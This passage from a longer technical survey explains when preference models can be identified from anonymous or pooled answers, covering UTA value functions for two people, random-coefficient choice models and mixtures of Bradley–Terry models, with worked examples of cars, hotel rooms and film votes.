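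If the breakpoint were at 180 km instead, Lea's answer would cross it and mix two slopes. The analyst would then need to ask a second question, starting from the lower answer and going back down: if a car with 150 km costs €30,000, at what price would one with 100 km be equally good? Max would say €20,000 and Lea €25,000, so both answers would stay inside the rectangle. If the breakpoint were at 120 km, both first answers would cross it, and the second question would start from 120 km at €30,000. Two questions are always enough to obtain a pair of slopes this way.

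The analyst now knows that one person has slope 1 and the other has slope 2. Since the names are arbitrary, the analyst can call the person with slope 1 Lea. The names are then fixed, and each new pair of slopes can be assigned to the two people in two ways.

The assignment can even change the values of the slopes. Suppose that on another price piece, €1,000 is worth 1 to Lea and 2 to Max, and the answers to a €1,000 price rise are 5 km and 10 km. If Lea answered 5 km, both people have slope 2 on range. If Max answered 5 km, Lea has slope 1 and Max has slope 4.

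If we measure n pairs of slopes without knowing which slope in each pair belongs to which person, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign them. With four criteria and five pieces each, each person has 20 slopes, one of which sets the unit. That leaves 19 pairs. Assigning the first pair only decides which person is called the first, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to assign the others. In a large crowd, unequal group sizes could show which answers belong together, but two people always give one answer each, so the groups are the same size whenever they disagree.

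### Questions that cross a breakpoint

Auriau and colleagues avoid this explosion by assigning each pair of slopes before they measure the next. They use questions that start in one rectangle and end in a neighbouring one, across a breakpoint.

Suppose the analyst knows that below 300 km, Lea's slope is 1 and Max's is 2. From questions within the rectangle above 300 km, the analyst can learn that the slopes there are 1 and 3, but not which slope is Lea's and which is Max's. More questions within that rectangle can't settle this, because the two answers are the same either way. For example, if the price rises by €4,000 and the starting range is exactly 300 km, the answers are 13.3 km and 40 km higher, whichever slope is Lea's.

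The next question keeps the same price rise but starts at 290 km, 10 km below the breakpoint. In units of €1,000 and 10 km, the loss is 4 and the starting point is 1 below the breakpoint. The first 10 km is worth 1 to Lea and 2 to Max, so above the breakpoint Lea still needs a gain of 3 and Max a gain of 2. Dividing each gain by that person's slope above the breakpoint gives the distance from the breakpoint to their answer.

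| Slopes above the breakpoint | Lea's distance | Max's distance | Answers the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lea 1, Max 3 | 3/1 = 3 | 2/3 | 306.7 km and 330 km |
| Lea 3, Max 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 2/1 = 2 | 310 km and 320 km |

Lea and Max reach the breakpoint with different amounts still to make up, so the answers differ and the analyst can tell which assignment is correct.

The same reasoning shows exactly when such a question fails. Suppose that €1,000 is worth 1 to both people, their slopes below the breakpoint are r and s, and the slopes above it are p and q, in unknown order. For a loss L that starts a distance d below the breakpoint, the distances to the answers are either

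(L − dr)/p and (L − ds)/q, or (L − dr)/q and (L − ds)/p.

These pairs are the same only if p = q or r = s. If p = q, there is nothing to assign. If r = s, both people reach the breakpoint with the same amount to make up, so the question can't distinguish them. If €1,000 is worth different amounts to the two people, the same result holds after dividing each person's range slopes by their price slope.

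The question must also be the right size, so that both answers pass the breakpoint but stop before the next one. Auriau and colleagues find such a question by trial, starting from the middle of the lower rectangle. If an answer goes too far, they halve the price rise and move closer to the corner. If an answer doesn't reach the breakpoint, they use it to work out how close to the breakpoint the next question should start. The analyst already knows the slopes below the breakpoint and the two candidates above it, so could also calculate a suitable question directly.

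### The full procedure

The procedure starts with two criteria and looks for a rectangle in which the two people give different answers. If they agree in every rectangle for every pair of criteria, they have the same preferences. If they differ in a rectangle, the analyst labels them by their slopes there and then works through the other pieces of both criteria in order. Each new piece requires a measurement within one rectangle and a question that crosses the breakpoint from the previous piece.

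Each further criterion needs a different kind of starting step, because it has no earlier piece to cross from. The analyst instead compares the new criterion's first piece with two pieces of a known criterion. Suppose the third criterion is luggage space, and Lea has to borrow any amount above €30,000, so €1,000 on the second price piece is worth 2 to Lea and still 1 to Max.

For a price rise of €2,000 on the first price piece, the two answers are 10 and 20 litres. The slopes on luggage are therefore 1 and 2 per 10 litres, in unknown order. The same price rise on the second piece lowers Lea's utility by 4 and Max's by 2. If Lea's slope is 1 and Max's is 2, Lea needs 40 litres to make up for it and Max needs 10. If Lea's is 2 and Max's is 1, they both need 20 litres.

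This step requires the known criterion to have two pieces on which the ratio of the two people's slopes is different. If price and range each have only one piece, the analyst can compare luggage with both instead.

With four criteria and five pieces each, the procedure needs 21 measurements within single rectangles, each taking one or two questions, and 16 questions that cross a breakpoint. If the analyst calculates these in advance and no coincidences occur, the total is between 37 and 58 questions, which is manageable given that each person has 19 unknown slopes.

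### A pair of people whom no questions can identify

The theorem is stated without exceptions, but the paper's appendices list two for the steps that assign slopes. A step may fail if both people give the same answer to one of its questions, or if the ratio between their slopes is the same on the two known pieces it uses.

Identical answers are usually harmless. In the luggage example, two answers of 20 litres would settle the assignment, because the other assignment would give 40 and 10 litres. If the answers are identical within a new rectangle, both people trade off the two criteria at the same rate there, so it doesn't matter which answer belongs to whom.

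The following counterexample, derived here, shows that equal ratios can cause trouble. Cars differ on two criteria, price and range. All cars cost between €20,000 and €30,000, and price has a single piece. Range runs from 100 to 700 km, with breakpoints at 300 and 500 km. In units of €10,000 and 100 km, price has length 1 and slope 1 for both people, and range has three pieces of length 2. Lea's slopes on range are (1, 1, 1) and Max's are (2, 1, 3). The table shows what each person would pay for an extra 10 km, and what happens if we swap their slopes on the last piece.

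| Range | Lea | Max | Lea after the swap | Max after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–300 km | €1,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| 300–500 km | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 500–700 km | €1,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 | €1,000 |

The swap produces a different pair of people without changing any anonymous answer. Before the swap, one person would pay at least as much as the other at every range. Afterwards, each would pay more than the other on one of the three pieces.

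The middle piece is worth €20,000 to both people, and prices differ by at most €10,000, so no price difference can make up for a change in range from below 300 km to above 500 km. Every question that has an answer is therefore about ranges that are all below 500 km or all above 300 km.

The swap changes nothing below 500 km, and above 300 km it only exchanges the two people's functions, so the same two answers come from different people. For example, if the price rises by €10,000 and the starting range is 450 km, the answers are 516.7 and 550 km. Lea gives the longer one before the swap, and Max gives it afterwards. Neither person can name a price that would make up for a change from below 300 km to above 500 km, before or after the swap.

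Comparisons don't help, because both people prefer a car with more than 500 km to one with less than 300 km, whatever the prices. Adding a breakpoint to the price scale wouldn't help either, as long as both people's slopes stayed at 1. All the theorem's assumptions hold in this example, so the theorem is false unless it excludes such cases.

However, identification is sometimes possible even when the procedure fails. If prices varied by €40,000, a single trade could cross the whole middle piece. Starting from 250 km and paying €40,000 more, Lea and Max would need 650 and 533 km before the swap, but 550 and 600 km after it. The paper's procedure never uses such a trade, because it crosses only one breakpoint at a time.

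A third criterion could also solve the problem if Lea and Max would pay different amounts for it. Comparing it with the first range piece would show which of them valued it more, and comparing it with the last piece would then show which slope there belongs to whom. Knowing that the same person gave two particular answers, one about short ranges and one about long ranges, would solve the problem immediately.

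The counterexample also requires both people to have exactly the same slope on the middle piece. If the slopes were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, this would happen with probability zero. The two models are therefore generically identifiable, which is still a strong result, though slightly weaker than the theorem as stated. They are not generically identifiable from pooled comparisons with one answer each, because more extreme functions can always account for those comparisons.

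### When answers are slightly wrong

Near coincidences still matter if people can't answer exactly. Suppose Max would pay €1,050 for 10 km on the middle piece, instead of €1,000. The analyst can now in principle assign the slopes on the last piece by starting from 450 km and raising the price by €10,000. The two people would answer 550 and 515.8 km under one assignment, and 547.5 and 516.7 km under the other. To tell the assignments apart, the analyst needs answers accurate to about a kilometre.

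Auriau and colleagues don't consider errors, and the slides say that standard sequences aren't meant for practical use. Bouyssou and Pirlot have reservations about this kind of questioning even with one person. Judgments of indifference are less firmly established than preferences, the options are often fictitious, and cognitive biases may affect the answers. An inaccurate answer also affects later ones, because each question starts from the previous answer.

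With two anonymous people, an error can also spread by mixing up who is who. Suppose a small mistake makes the analyst assign the slopes on one range piece to the wrong people. At the next breakpoint, the analyst will then swap the amounts that Max and Lea have left to make up, so the answers will fit perfectly if the next pair of slopes is swapped too. The rest of the two range functions will therefore be exchanged, and later questions of the same kind can't reveal the mistake. Repeating the question at the original breakpoint could reveal it, as could a trade long enough to cross several pieces.

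### How much less informative data leave open

In most real data sets, the analyst can't choose the questions, people give preferences instead of exact indifferences, and each question has only one answer. Auriau and colleagues measure how much these differences matter in diameter experiments that compare five kinds of data. Their talk was accepted for a meeting in Brussels on 16–17 April 2026 (De Smet and Pirlot, 2026, *DA2PL 2026 Workshop*), and the slides went online in June.

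| Questions | Kind of answer | Who answers each question |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen one at a time | Indifference | Both people |
| Given in advance | Indifference | Both people |
| Given in advance | Preference | Both people |
| Given in advance | Indifference | One person |
| Given in advance | Preference | One person |

The first row describes the theorem's setting, and the last describes the problem that the 2024 mixed-integer program addresses. For each kind of data, the researchers draw random pairs of UTA models and compute the diameter, which is the largest distance between two solutions that fit all the answers.

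Part of the ranking follows from logic alone. If we remove one person's answer to a question, every solution that fitted before still fits, so the diameter can't get smaller. The same is true if we replace an indifference with a preference that follows from it. Among questions given in advance, indifferences from both people must therefore leave the smallest diameter, and preferences from one person the largest, provided the questions correspond. This argument doesn't rank preferences from both people against indifferences from one person or show how large the differences are, but an experiment can do both.

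Enough preferences from both people contain the same information as indifferences. As the dealer raises the price of a car with more range, the number of people who accept falls from two to one at one person's limit, and from one to zero at the other's. The dealer needs about seven comparisons to find a limit to within €100 on a scale of €10,000, halving the interval each time. Replacing one indifference question can therefore take up to 14 comparisons, seven for each limit.

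One person's indifference between two options can also exclude solutions that are too extreme, even with a single anonymous answer per question. If Lea's function is an average of two more extreme functions, pooled preferences can't rule those out. But when Lea is exactly indifferent, one of the extreme functions may score the first option higher and the other the second, in which case neither fits her answer.

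The diameter is a demanding measure because it depends on the worst remaining solution. Suppose an analyst has measured every slope exactly but hasn't assigned the slopes on one piece. Only two solutions remain, but the diameter is the distance between them, which may still be large. One more question could then reduce it to zero. With preferences, the diameter would probably shrink more gradually, because each answer cuts off part of a continuous region.

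Random models almost never have exactly equal slopes, so the experiments probably don't include a case like Lea and Max's. They are more useful for judging how quickly the data narrow down typical pairs of models.

### More people and other curves

Auriau and colleagues leave open how to identify more than two people. They expect the questions to extend easily, but the procedure may not. With three people, each new set of slopes can be assigned in six ways instead of two, and a question that crosses a breakpoint can fail in a new way.

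For example, suppose three people have slopes 8, 1 and 5 below a breakpoint and, in the same order, 1, 2 and 8 above it. All have slope 1 on the other criterion. Each person says what gain, starting 1 below the breakpoint, would make up for a loss of 9 on the other criterion. Reaching the breakpoint leaves 1, 8 and 4 of the loss to make up, so their answers are 1, 4 and ½ above it. If the upper slopes were instead 2, 8 and 1, the answers would be ½, 1 and 4, so anonymous answers don't distinguish the two cases. This couldn't happen with only two people if their slopes differed on both pieces, as these three people's do.

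Starting ½ below the breakpoint solves the problem in this case, because the true answers are then 5, 4.25 and 0.81, while the other assignment predicts 2.5, 1.06 and 6.5. A general procedure would need a proof that a finite number of additional questions removes such ambiguities in all but exceptional cases.

The other open problem is the case where the marginal value functions can be any increasing curves. No finite number of questions can determine an arbitrary curve exactly, even for one person, so the analyst would have to aim for an approximation that improves with more questions. If the curves are smooth, very small trades at neighbouring points give nearly the same pair of exchange rates. The analyst could therefore follow each person's rate from one point to the next as long as the two rates stayed apart. Where the rates met, the analyst would again need another way to tell which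 person was which.

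## Recovering the spread of weights when each person answers once

Lea and Max each answered every question. In a large market, an analyst is more likely to have thousands of buyers who each answer only one. Economists use random-coefficient models for such data. In these models, each person's weights are drawn from an unknown distribution, which the analyst tries to recover.

With one answer per person, the data contain only the share of people who choose each option in each question. The mixed-integer program for pooled comparisons doesn't use these shares, so it can't rule out groups that are too extreme. If questions are assigned to people at random, the shares can be enough to identify every group's weights and size.

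### Jumps in the share of buyers who accept

Suppose 70% of buyers are commuters, who put weight w = 1/3 on range, 30% are travellers, who put w = 2/3 on it, and nobody makes mistakes. The dealer offers each buyer an extra 100 km of range at a random price. A buyer accepts if their w is above the minimum set by that price.

| Price of an extra 100 km | Required weight on range | Share who accept |
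|---|---|---|
| Below €5,000 | Below 1/3 | 100% |
| €5,000 to €20,000 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 30% |
| Above €20,000 | Above 2/3 | 0% |

As the required weight rises, the share drops by 70 percentage points at 1/3 and by 30 points at 2/3. Each drop occurs at one group's weight, and its size is that group's share.

The analyst doesn't need to know in advance how many groups there are, or whether there are any. The share of buyers who accept at a required weight t is the share whose weight is above t. If weights vary continuously, this share falls gradually as t rises instead of jumping, and the curve still gives the whole distribution of weights.

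### Several criteria

With three criteria, each buyer has two unknown trade-offs. Everyone prefers a lower price, so we can describe buyers by what they would pay for an extra 100 km of range and for an extra 100 litres of luggage space. Asking about both improvements at once can show which amounts belong to the same buyer, but asking about each separately doesn't, as with the earlier pooled answers about range and luggage space.

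For example, suppose half the buyers in one population would pay €20,000 for either improvement and the other half would pay €5,000 for either. In a second population, half would pay €20,000 for range and €5,000 for luggage space, and the other half the reverse. If the dealer offers both improvements together for €30,000, half the buyers in the first population accept, because the bundle is worth €40,000 to them. In the second population, the bundle is worth €25,000 to everyone, so nobody accepts. Questions about bundles can therefore recover some of the information lost when answers aren't linked.

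If there are at most K groups, K + 1 kinds of bundle are enough, provided that each has a different ratio of range to luggage space and the dealer can vary its price freely. Suppose two different populations gave the same answers about all K + 1 bundles. Each group can be plotted as a point, with its payment for range on one axis and its payment for luggage space on the other. At some point, the first population has a larger share of people than the second. For each kind of bundle, the people who would pay the same amount as those at this point lie on a line through it. Both populations must have the same share of people on that line, so the second must have another group somewhere on it. The K + 1 lines meet only at the chosen point, so the second population would need at least K + 1 groups, but it has at most K.

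The same argument works with n criteria, using planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of lines. It requires (n − 2)K + 1 kinds of bundle, chosen so that none can be formed by combining n − 2 of the others. With four criteria and five groups, that is 11 kinds.

UTA models fit this framework if we treat each piece of a marginal value function as a separate criterion. A change from 290 to 320 km is then a bundle of 10 km from the piece below 300 km and 20 km from the piece above. However, not every bundle is possible, because a car can't gain range below 300 km and above 500 km without also gaining the 200 km in between.

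### Why people must agree about something

The argument for several criteria relied on everyone preferring a lower price. Without some agreement of this kind, opposite preferences can cancel out.

Suppose hotel guests choose between rooms that differ in floor and distance from the lift. Half the guests want a high floor near the lift, and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. The two halves prefer different rooms in any pair the hotel offers, so the split is always 50–50. The same would happen if half wanted a high floor far from the lift and half wanted the opposite, or if everyone chose at random.

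Unequal groups solve only part of the problem. If two groups with opposite preferences split 60–40, the data show which preference leads by 20 points, but the remaining 80% of guests could be any pairs of equal-sized groups with opposite preferences.

Adding the price of the room to the questions removes the ambiguity if everyone prefers to pay less, because no two guests then have exactly opposite weights. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) uses a more general condition. If we plot each person's weights as an arrow from the origin, all the arrows must lie on one side of some plane through the origin. The analyst doesn't need to know which plane, and can test the condition with enough data.

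### Theorems with noise

Ichimura and Thompson (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, prove a general version of the jump argument that allows for noise. In their model, a person accepts an offer if

ε + x₁β₁ + … + xₙβₙ ≥ 0,

where the x's are the differences between the options, the β's are the person's weights, and ε is a random term that makes the person more or less likely to accept. With one answer per person, the data can't show whether ε is a lasting tendency or a momentary mistake, so the model treats it as one more weight. The theorem has three main assumptions:

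- One weight has the same known sign for everyone, so the analyst can set its size to 1.
- The weights and ε are independent of the question.
- The questions cover all combinations of differences, without gaps or upper limits.

Unlimited answers then identify the joint distribution of the weights and ε, whatever its shape. As in the example with bundles, varying one difference while holding the others in fixed proportions gives the distribution of one weighted sum. The distributions of all such sums determine the joint distribution. The journal version, *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients* (1998), replaces the first assumption with a condition like Gautier and Kitamura's.

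The third assumption is the hardest to meet. It excludes yes-or-no features, such as whether a car has a tow bar, and any criterion with a limited range. Gautier and Kitamura also need unlimited continuous variation, but they show how to include yes-or-no features if the weight on each of them, and on at least one continuous criterion, is the same for everyone.

Fixing the size of one weight also affects what the results mean. Ichimura and Thompson show that rescaling different people's weights by different amounts can produce any correlation between the weights without changing any answers, so they advise caution about the correlations such studies report. The amount people would pay for each improvement doesn't depend on the scale.

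In *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) assume that noise follows the logit formula, as in latent class models. This stronger assumption about noise lets them assume less about the questions. The options' features need only vary continuously over a small range.

Small variation is enough because averaging logit curves produces a real analytic function, one so smooth that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere else. Fox and colleagues showed this for weights within a bounded range, and *Real analytic discrete choice models of demand* extends the result to any distribution of weights.

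But the spread of weights can be almost impossible to estimate in practice, even when it can be recovered in principle. Suppose two cars differ only in price, and buyers follow the logit formula with a weight of β on each €10,000 saved. In one population, everyone has β = 2. In another, half the buyers have β = 1 and half have β = 3. At a price difference of €10,000, 88.1% of the first population and 84.2% of the second choose the cheaper car. About 350 answers are enough to make this gap twice the standard error. At a difference of €1,000, the shares are 54.98% and 54.97%, and reaching the same ratio takes about 65 million answers.

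Li, Zhang and Bing (November 2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, prove that one answer per person, with logit noise, is enough to identify any finite number of groups, even if there are more groups than criteria. The differences between options can be bounded, as long as they include every combination of sufficiently small differences. The weights must have a known upper bound, no group can have zero weight on every criterion, and no two groups can have exactly opposite weights.

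The last two conditions are needed because opposite weights can still cancel under the logit formula when people choose between two options. A third option can help. Suppose two groups of guests, equal in size but with opposite weights, score three rooms at 2, 0 and −2 and at −2, 0 and 2. Under the logit formula, only 12% of guests choose the room that both groups score at 0, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random.

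### When noise looks like variety

If the share who accept falls smoothly as the price rises, buyers may have many different weights, or they may all have the same weights and choose inconsistently. Suppose everyone values an offer at 5 × range − 4 × price, in units of 100 km and €10,000, so 100 km is worth €12,500 to each buyer. With logit noise, 73% accept 100 km for €10,000. Perfectly consistent buyers could produce the same share at every price if the amounts they would pay for 100 km were spread around €12,500 in the right way.

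More answers about 100 km can't separate the two explanations unless the analyst knows how much noise there is. But the dealer can separate them by doubling both the extra range and the extra price. A consistent buyer who accepts 100 km for €10,000 also accepts 200 km for €20,000. An inconsistent buyer chooses the better option more often, because the difference in value doubles while the noise stays the same.

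The table adds a third population of 70% commuters and 30% travellers, with logit noise and the value functions from the latent class example.

| Offer | One noisy group | Many consistent buyers | Noisy commuters and travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km for €10,000 | 73% | 73% | 41% |
| 200 km for €20,000 | 88% | 73% | 35% |
| 400 km for €40,000 | 98% | 73% | 31% |

In the third population, the share approaches 30%, the travellers' true share. Larger offers reduce the effect of noise until the jumps reappear. This helps to explain why theorems that don't specify the noise distribution require questions with no upper limit on the size of the offers.

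The test works only if values are linear and the noise has a fixed scale. If a second 100 km is worth less than the first, some consistent buyers will accept the smaller offer but decline the larger one. The noise may also grow with the offer if larger trade-offs are harder to judge. If it doubles when the offer doubles, the noisy group would accept 73% of the time in both cases and look perfectly consistent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that choices between a finite number of options can't uniquely determine how hard each comparison is without further assumptions.

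Saravanan and colleagues propose asking the same people again. Surveys can also ask people how likely they are to choose an option. *Is the distribution of resolvable uncertainty Type I extreme value?* (2025) uses such probabilities to test the distribution that the logit formula assumes.

### Group sizes as labels

The sizes of the jumps can also show which weights belong to the same group. Suppose 70% of a large population have Lea's value function and 30% have Max's. Between 500 and 700 km, Lea would pay up to €1,000 for an extra 10 km and Max would pay up to €3,000. At €2,000, 30% of the population would accept. If Lea and Max exchanged their slopes on this piece, 70% would accept. If the groups were equal in size, half would accept in both cases, so the swap would remain undetectable, as it was when Lea and Max answered anonymously.

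This works for any two groups of different sizes, but similar sizes are hard to tell apart. If the groups make up 70% and 30% of the population, a few dozen answers to one offer will usually show which group accepted. If they make up 51% and 49%, it takes about 2,500 answers for the difference to reach two standard errors.

With three groups, it can be unclear which group is which even when their sizes all differ. Suppose the groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, and the two smaller ones would pay the same amount for extra luggage space. As the price changes, the share of people who accept jumps twice, by 50 points each time, so we can't tell which jump comes from the largest group. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% avoid this problem because no two different combinations of groups have the same total. Questions about bundles may resolve the ambiguity when group sizes don't.

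The labels also depend on the mix of buyers being the same for every question. In a sales log, travellers may be more likely to visit dealers who sell long-range cars, so the 30% who accept one offer may be a different kind of buyer from the 30% who accept another. Assigning questions at random avoids this. When questions aren't assigned at random, Gautier and Kitamura suggest using an instrument, a variable that changes the options people see but is unrelated to their preferences. A tax that affects prices in some regions might qualify.

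### Estimating the distribution

The usual approach is to choose the distribution of weights that makes the observed answers most probable. Ichimura and Thompson show that with N answers, there is always a best-fitting distribution with at most N sets of weights. The estimate can therefore consist of separate sets of weights even if people's weights vary continuously, so these sets aren't evidence of real groups.

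Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007), in *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions*, propose a simpler calculation. The analyst lists many possible sets of weights in advance and calculates the probability that a person with each set would accept each offer. The predicted share of people who accept an offer is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the unknown share of the population with each set. This average is linear in the unknown shares, so the analyst can estimate them by linear regression, constrained so that no share is negative. The method avoids the local optima of EM, but its accuracy depends on the list of sets.

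In simulations with 1,000 answers and three weights, one of them fixed, Ichimura and Thompson compared their estimator with one that assumes normally distributed weights. When the true distribution had two separate peaks, their estimator's typical error in predicting the share of people who accept was at most about 7 percentage points, while the other method's exceeded 10 points for some questions. Their estimate showed both peaks but also a lot of false detail.

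Predicting shares is much easier than recovering the weights behind them. Li and colleagues prove that if weights and differences are bounded, the mean squared error of their predicted shares falls almost in proportion to 1/N. Halving the typical error therefore takes roughly four times as many answers. But quite different weights can produce nearly identical shares, as in the population where β = 2 and the one where β is 1 or 3.

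For the distribution of weights itself, Gautier and Kitamura's estimator has an error that shrinks at the rate

N^(−s/(2s + 2d − 1))

under favourable conditions, apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of weights, including ε, and s measures how smooth the distribution is. With s = 2 and three weights, halving the error takes about 23 times as many answers. With six weights, it takes about 180 times as many. Assuming a small number of groups, or giving some criteria the same weight for everyone, makes the problem easier, but the results then depend on that assumption.

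### When there are only a few questions

Most surveys contain a limited number of distinct questions, and collecting more answers to them can still leave parts of the spread of weights unknown. Suppose the dealer offers 100 km only at €10,000 and €15,000, and 30% of buyers accept at each price. If buyers are consistent, 70% have a weight on range below 0.5 and 30% have one above 0.6. At €12,000, exactly 30% would accept. At €18,000, the share could be anywhere from zero to 30%, and at €4,000, anywhere from 30% to 100%.

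*Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for estimating such bounds, including when choices are noisy. If the observed shares impose r restrictions on the distribution of preferences, any prediction within the bounds can come from a population with at most r + 2 kinds of people. A model with a few groups can therefore fit the data perfectly and still predict poorly for a new product.

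Stronger assumptions about the weights can make up for some missing questions. Gaillac and Gautier (2021), in *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models*, restrict the distribution of weights and show that features with limited variation can then be enough to recover it. Their results cover some cases where the features take only discrete values, as long as there are infinitely many of these values.

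In the extreme case, everyone answers the same question. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) studies when the share of people choosing each option reveals the size of each group. Its condition is that the analyst can match every group to a different option that its members might choose. For example, if commuters always choose a cheap car and travellers might choose either that or a long-range car, the analyst can match commuters to the cheap car and travellers to the long-range one.

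If the analyst knows how often each group chooses each car, the matching condition ensures that the shares determine the group sizes in all but exceptional cases. Knowing only which choices are possible for each group is not enough, although the paper presents it as sufficient. For example, if 30% of buyers choose the long-range car, travellers could be 30% of the population and always choose it, or 60% and choose it half the time.

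## Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models on a fixed list of options

The dealer in the previous section could vary range and price freely, and most of the identifiability results depended on this. A film club that votes on a list of films can't vary its options in this way. It can ask about every pair, but n films make only n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and nobody has rated the films on any criteria.

The usual model for such votes is the Bradley–Terry model from the concert hall study, in which film i beats film j with probability cᵢ / (cᵢ + cⱼ). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this is a logistic regression with one indicator variable per option. It is therefore an additive value function with one criterion per film. Film i has level 1 on criterion i and 0 on all the others, so its total value is ln cᵢ.

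Because each criterion applies to only one film, learning about one film's score doesn't help to predict another's. A vote for film A over film B puts no limit on the score of film C, and the club knows nothing about a new film until people have voted on it. By contrast, a buyer's answer about one car helps to predict answers about any car with a similar range and price.

### Pooled votes on pairs

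Suppose a share p of the club's members have scores a₁, …, aₙ and the rest have scores b₁, …, bₙ. If the votes are pooled, all the club can learn about films i and j is the share of votes for i, which approaches

p × aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ) + (1 − p) × bᵢ / (bᵢ + bⱼ).

Each pair gives one such equation. Only the ratios between a group's scores matter, so we can set the first film's score to 1 in both groups. That leaves n − 1 unknown scores per group and the unknown share p.

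| Films | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 |

With four films, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so almost every two-group population gives the same six vote shares as infinitely many others. With five films, there is one more equation than unknowns. This doesn't prove that the solution is unique, as Goodman's example with three groups and four questions showed.

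Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settle the question in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*. They prove that with two groups and at least five options, the shares of votes on all pairs generically identify both groups' scores and the share p. Their proof for five options works as follows:

1. Multiply out the denominators to turn the ten equations into polynomial equations. The true scores and the true share appear in the coefficients. Additional equations exclude false solutions in which a denominator is zero.
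2. Note that there are normally at least two solutions, the true one and the same one with the names of the groups exchanged.
3. Pick one test case and count its solutions. Zhang and colleagues chose scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one group and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 in the other, with 30% of people in the first group. The algebra software Magma confirmed that there are exactly two solutions, even among the complex numbers.
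4. Extend the result to almost all other cases. A theorem from algebraic geometry implies that if a suitable test case has only two solutions, more than two can occur only on a set of measure zero.

A test case can have fewer solutions than normal because some solutions have gone to infinity. For example, the equation (1 − tx)x = 0 has two solutions, x = 0 and x = 1/t, for every t except 0, where only x = 0 remains. Someone who tested only t = 0 would wrongly conclude that the equation normally has one solution. To avoid such cases, Zhang and colleagues compute a Gröbner basis, which simplifies polynomial equations much as elimination simplifies linear ones, and check that none of its coefficients vanish in the test case.

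Longer lists are easier, because the scores of the first five films help determine the rest. Comparing a new film with one whose scores are known gives, after multiplying out, a linear equation in three quantities: the new film's score in each group and the product of these two scores. Three such comparisons are therefore normally enough to find the new film's scores. By this argument, which goes slightly beyond the published proof, a club with 100 films would need votes on only 295 pairs instead of all 4,950.

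The theorem treats p as one of the unknowns, so populations with exactly equal groups form a set of measure zero, which the theorem doesn't cover. When p is known, each value needs its own test case. Zhang and colleagues work through p = 0.7 and state that the same procedure can check other values.

### Two opposed groups

One exception resembles the hotel guests with opposite preferences. Suppose the club has two equally large groups, and a film with score cᵢ in one group has score 1/cᵢ in the other. The share of votes for film i over film j is then

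½ × cᵢ / (cᵢ + cⱼ) + ½ × (1/cᵢ) / (1/cᵢ + 1/cⱼ) = ½ × cᵢ / (cᵢ + cⱼ) + ½ × cⱼ / (cᵢ + cⱼ) = ½.

If two equally large groups have reciprocal scores, every pair splits fifty-fifty. For example, one group could score five films at 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼ and the other at ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, and the votes would look like coin tosses. Adding more films or more votes doesn't help recover the scores.

With five films, these populations form a four-dimensional family in a nine-dimensional space, so a population drawn at random would almost certainly not belong to it. But real populations aren't drawn at random. A dispute with two sides could produce nearly opposite groups, and problems can arise even without exact equality, as we will see below.

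### What choices among three options add

The club can get a different kind of information by also asking people to pick one film out of three. In a single Bradley–Terry population, with the logit formula used for larger sets, adding a third film takes the same fraction of votes from each of the first two, but in a mixture it takes a larger fraction from whichever of the two is favoured by the group that likes the third.

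*Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) illustrates this with researchers choosing where to submit a paper. Suppose 60% work on computer vision and always choose a vision conference, and the other 40% are divided equally between two machine-learning conferences. If one of the machine-learning conferences closes, the vision conference still gets 60% of the papers. A single logit model fitted to the original three-way choice would predict 75%.

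Choices among three options can also separate opposed groups, as they did for the hotel guests. The following three populations, adapted from the same paper, each split fifty-fifty on every pair of films.

| Population | Scores of A, B, C in one half | Scores of A, B, C in the other half | Share choosing C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves score A and B equally | 4, 4, 1 | ¼, ¼, 1 | 39% |
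| One half prefers A, the other B | 4, ¼, 1 | ¼, 4, 1 | 19% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |

C does well in the first population because half the members like it best, but it rarely wins in the second, where it is everyone's middle choice.

Chierichetti and colleagues prove that if the two groups are equally large, choices from all pairs and all sets of three identify both groups' scores for any list of three or more options. Unlike the theorem about pairs, this one has no exceptions, except that the two groups' labels can be swapped.

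There are again exceptions when the groups differ in size. Suppose everyone gives every film a score of 1, except film A. In one population, two-thirds of members score A at 4/9 and the other third score it at 64. In another, two-thirds score it at 4 and the other third at 0. In both populations, A gets 53.3% of the votes against one other film and 44.4% against two. The vote shares first differ when people choose from four films, where A gets 40.4% in the first population and 38.1% in the second. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow a score of exactly 0, but Chierichetti and colleagues note that the example can be changed to use only positive scores.

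Tang (2020) shows in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* that such exceptions are rare. With three options and known group sizes, one unknown score normally determines all the others and must solve an equation of degree four, so there are at most four candidates. The remaining equations rule out the false ones except on a set of measure zero. Based on numerical experiments, Tang conjectures that with four or more options, choices from all subsets identify every such mixture.

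The table summarizes these results for two groups. A full ranking contains more information than the other kinds of vote, because all its comparisons come from the same person.

| Votes | Number of options | Populations identified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5 or more | Almost all | Zhang and colleagues |
| Sets of three | 4 or more | Almost all | Zhang and colleagues |
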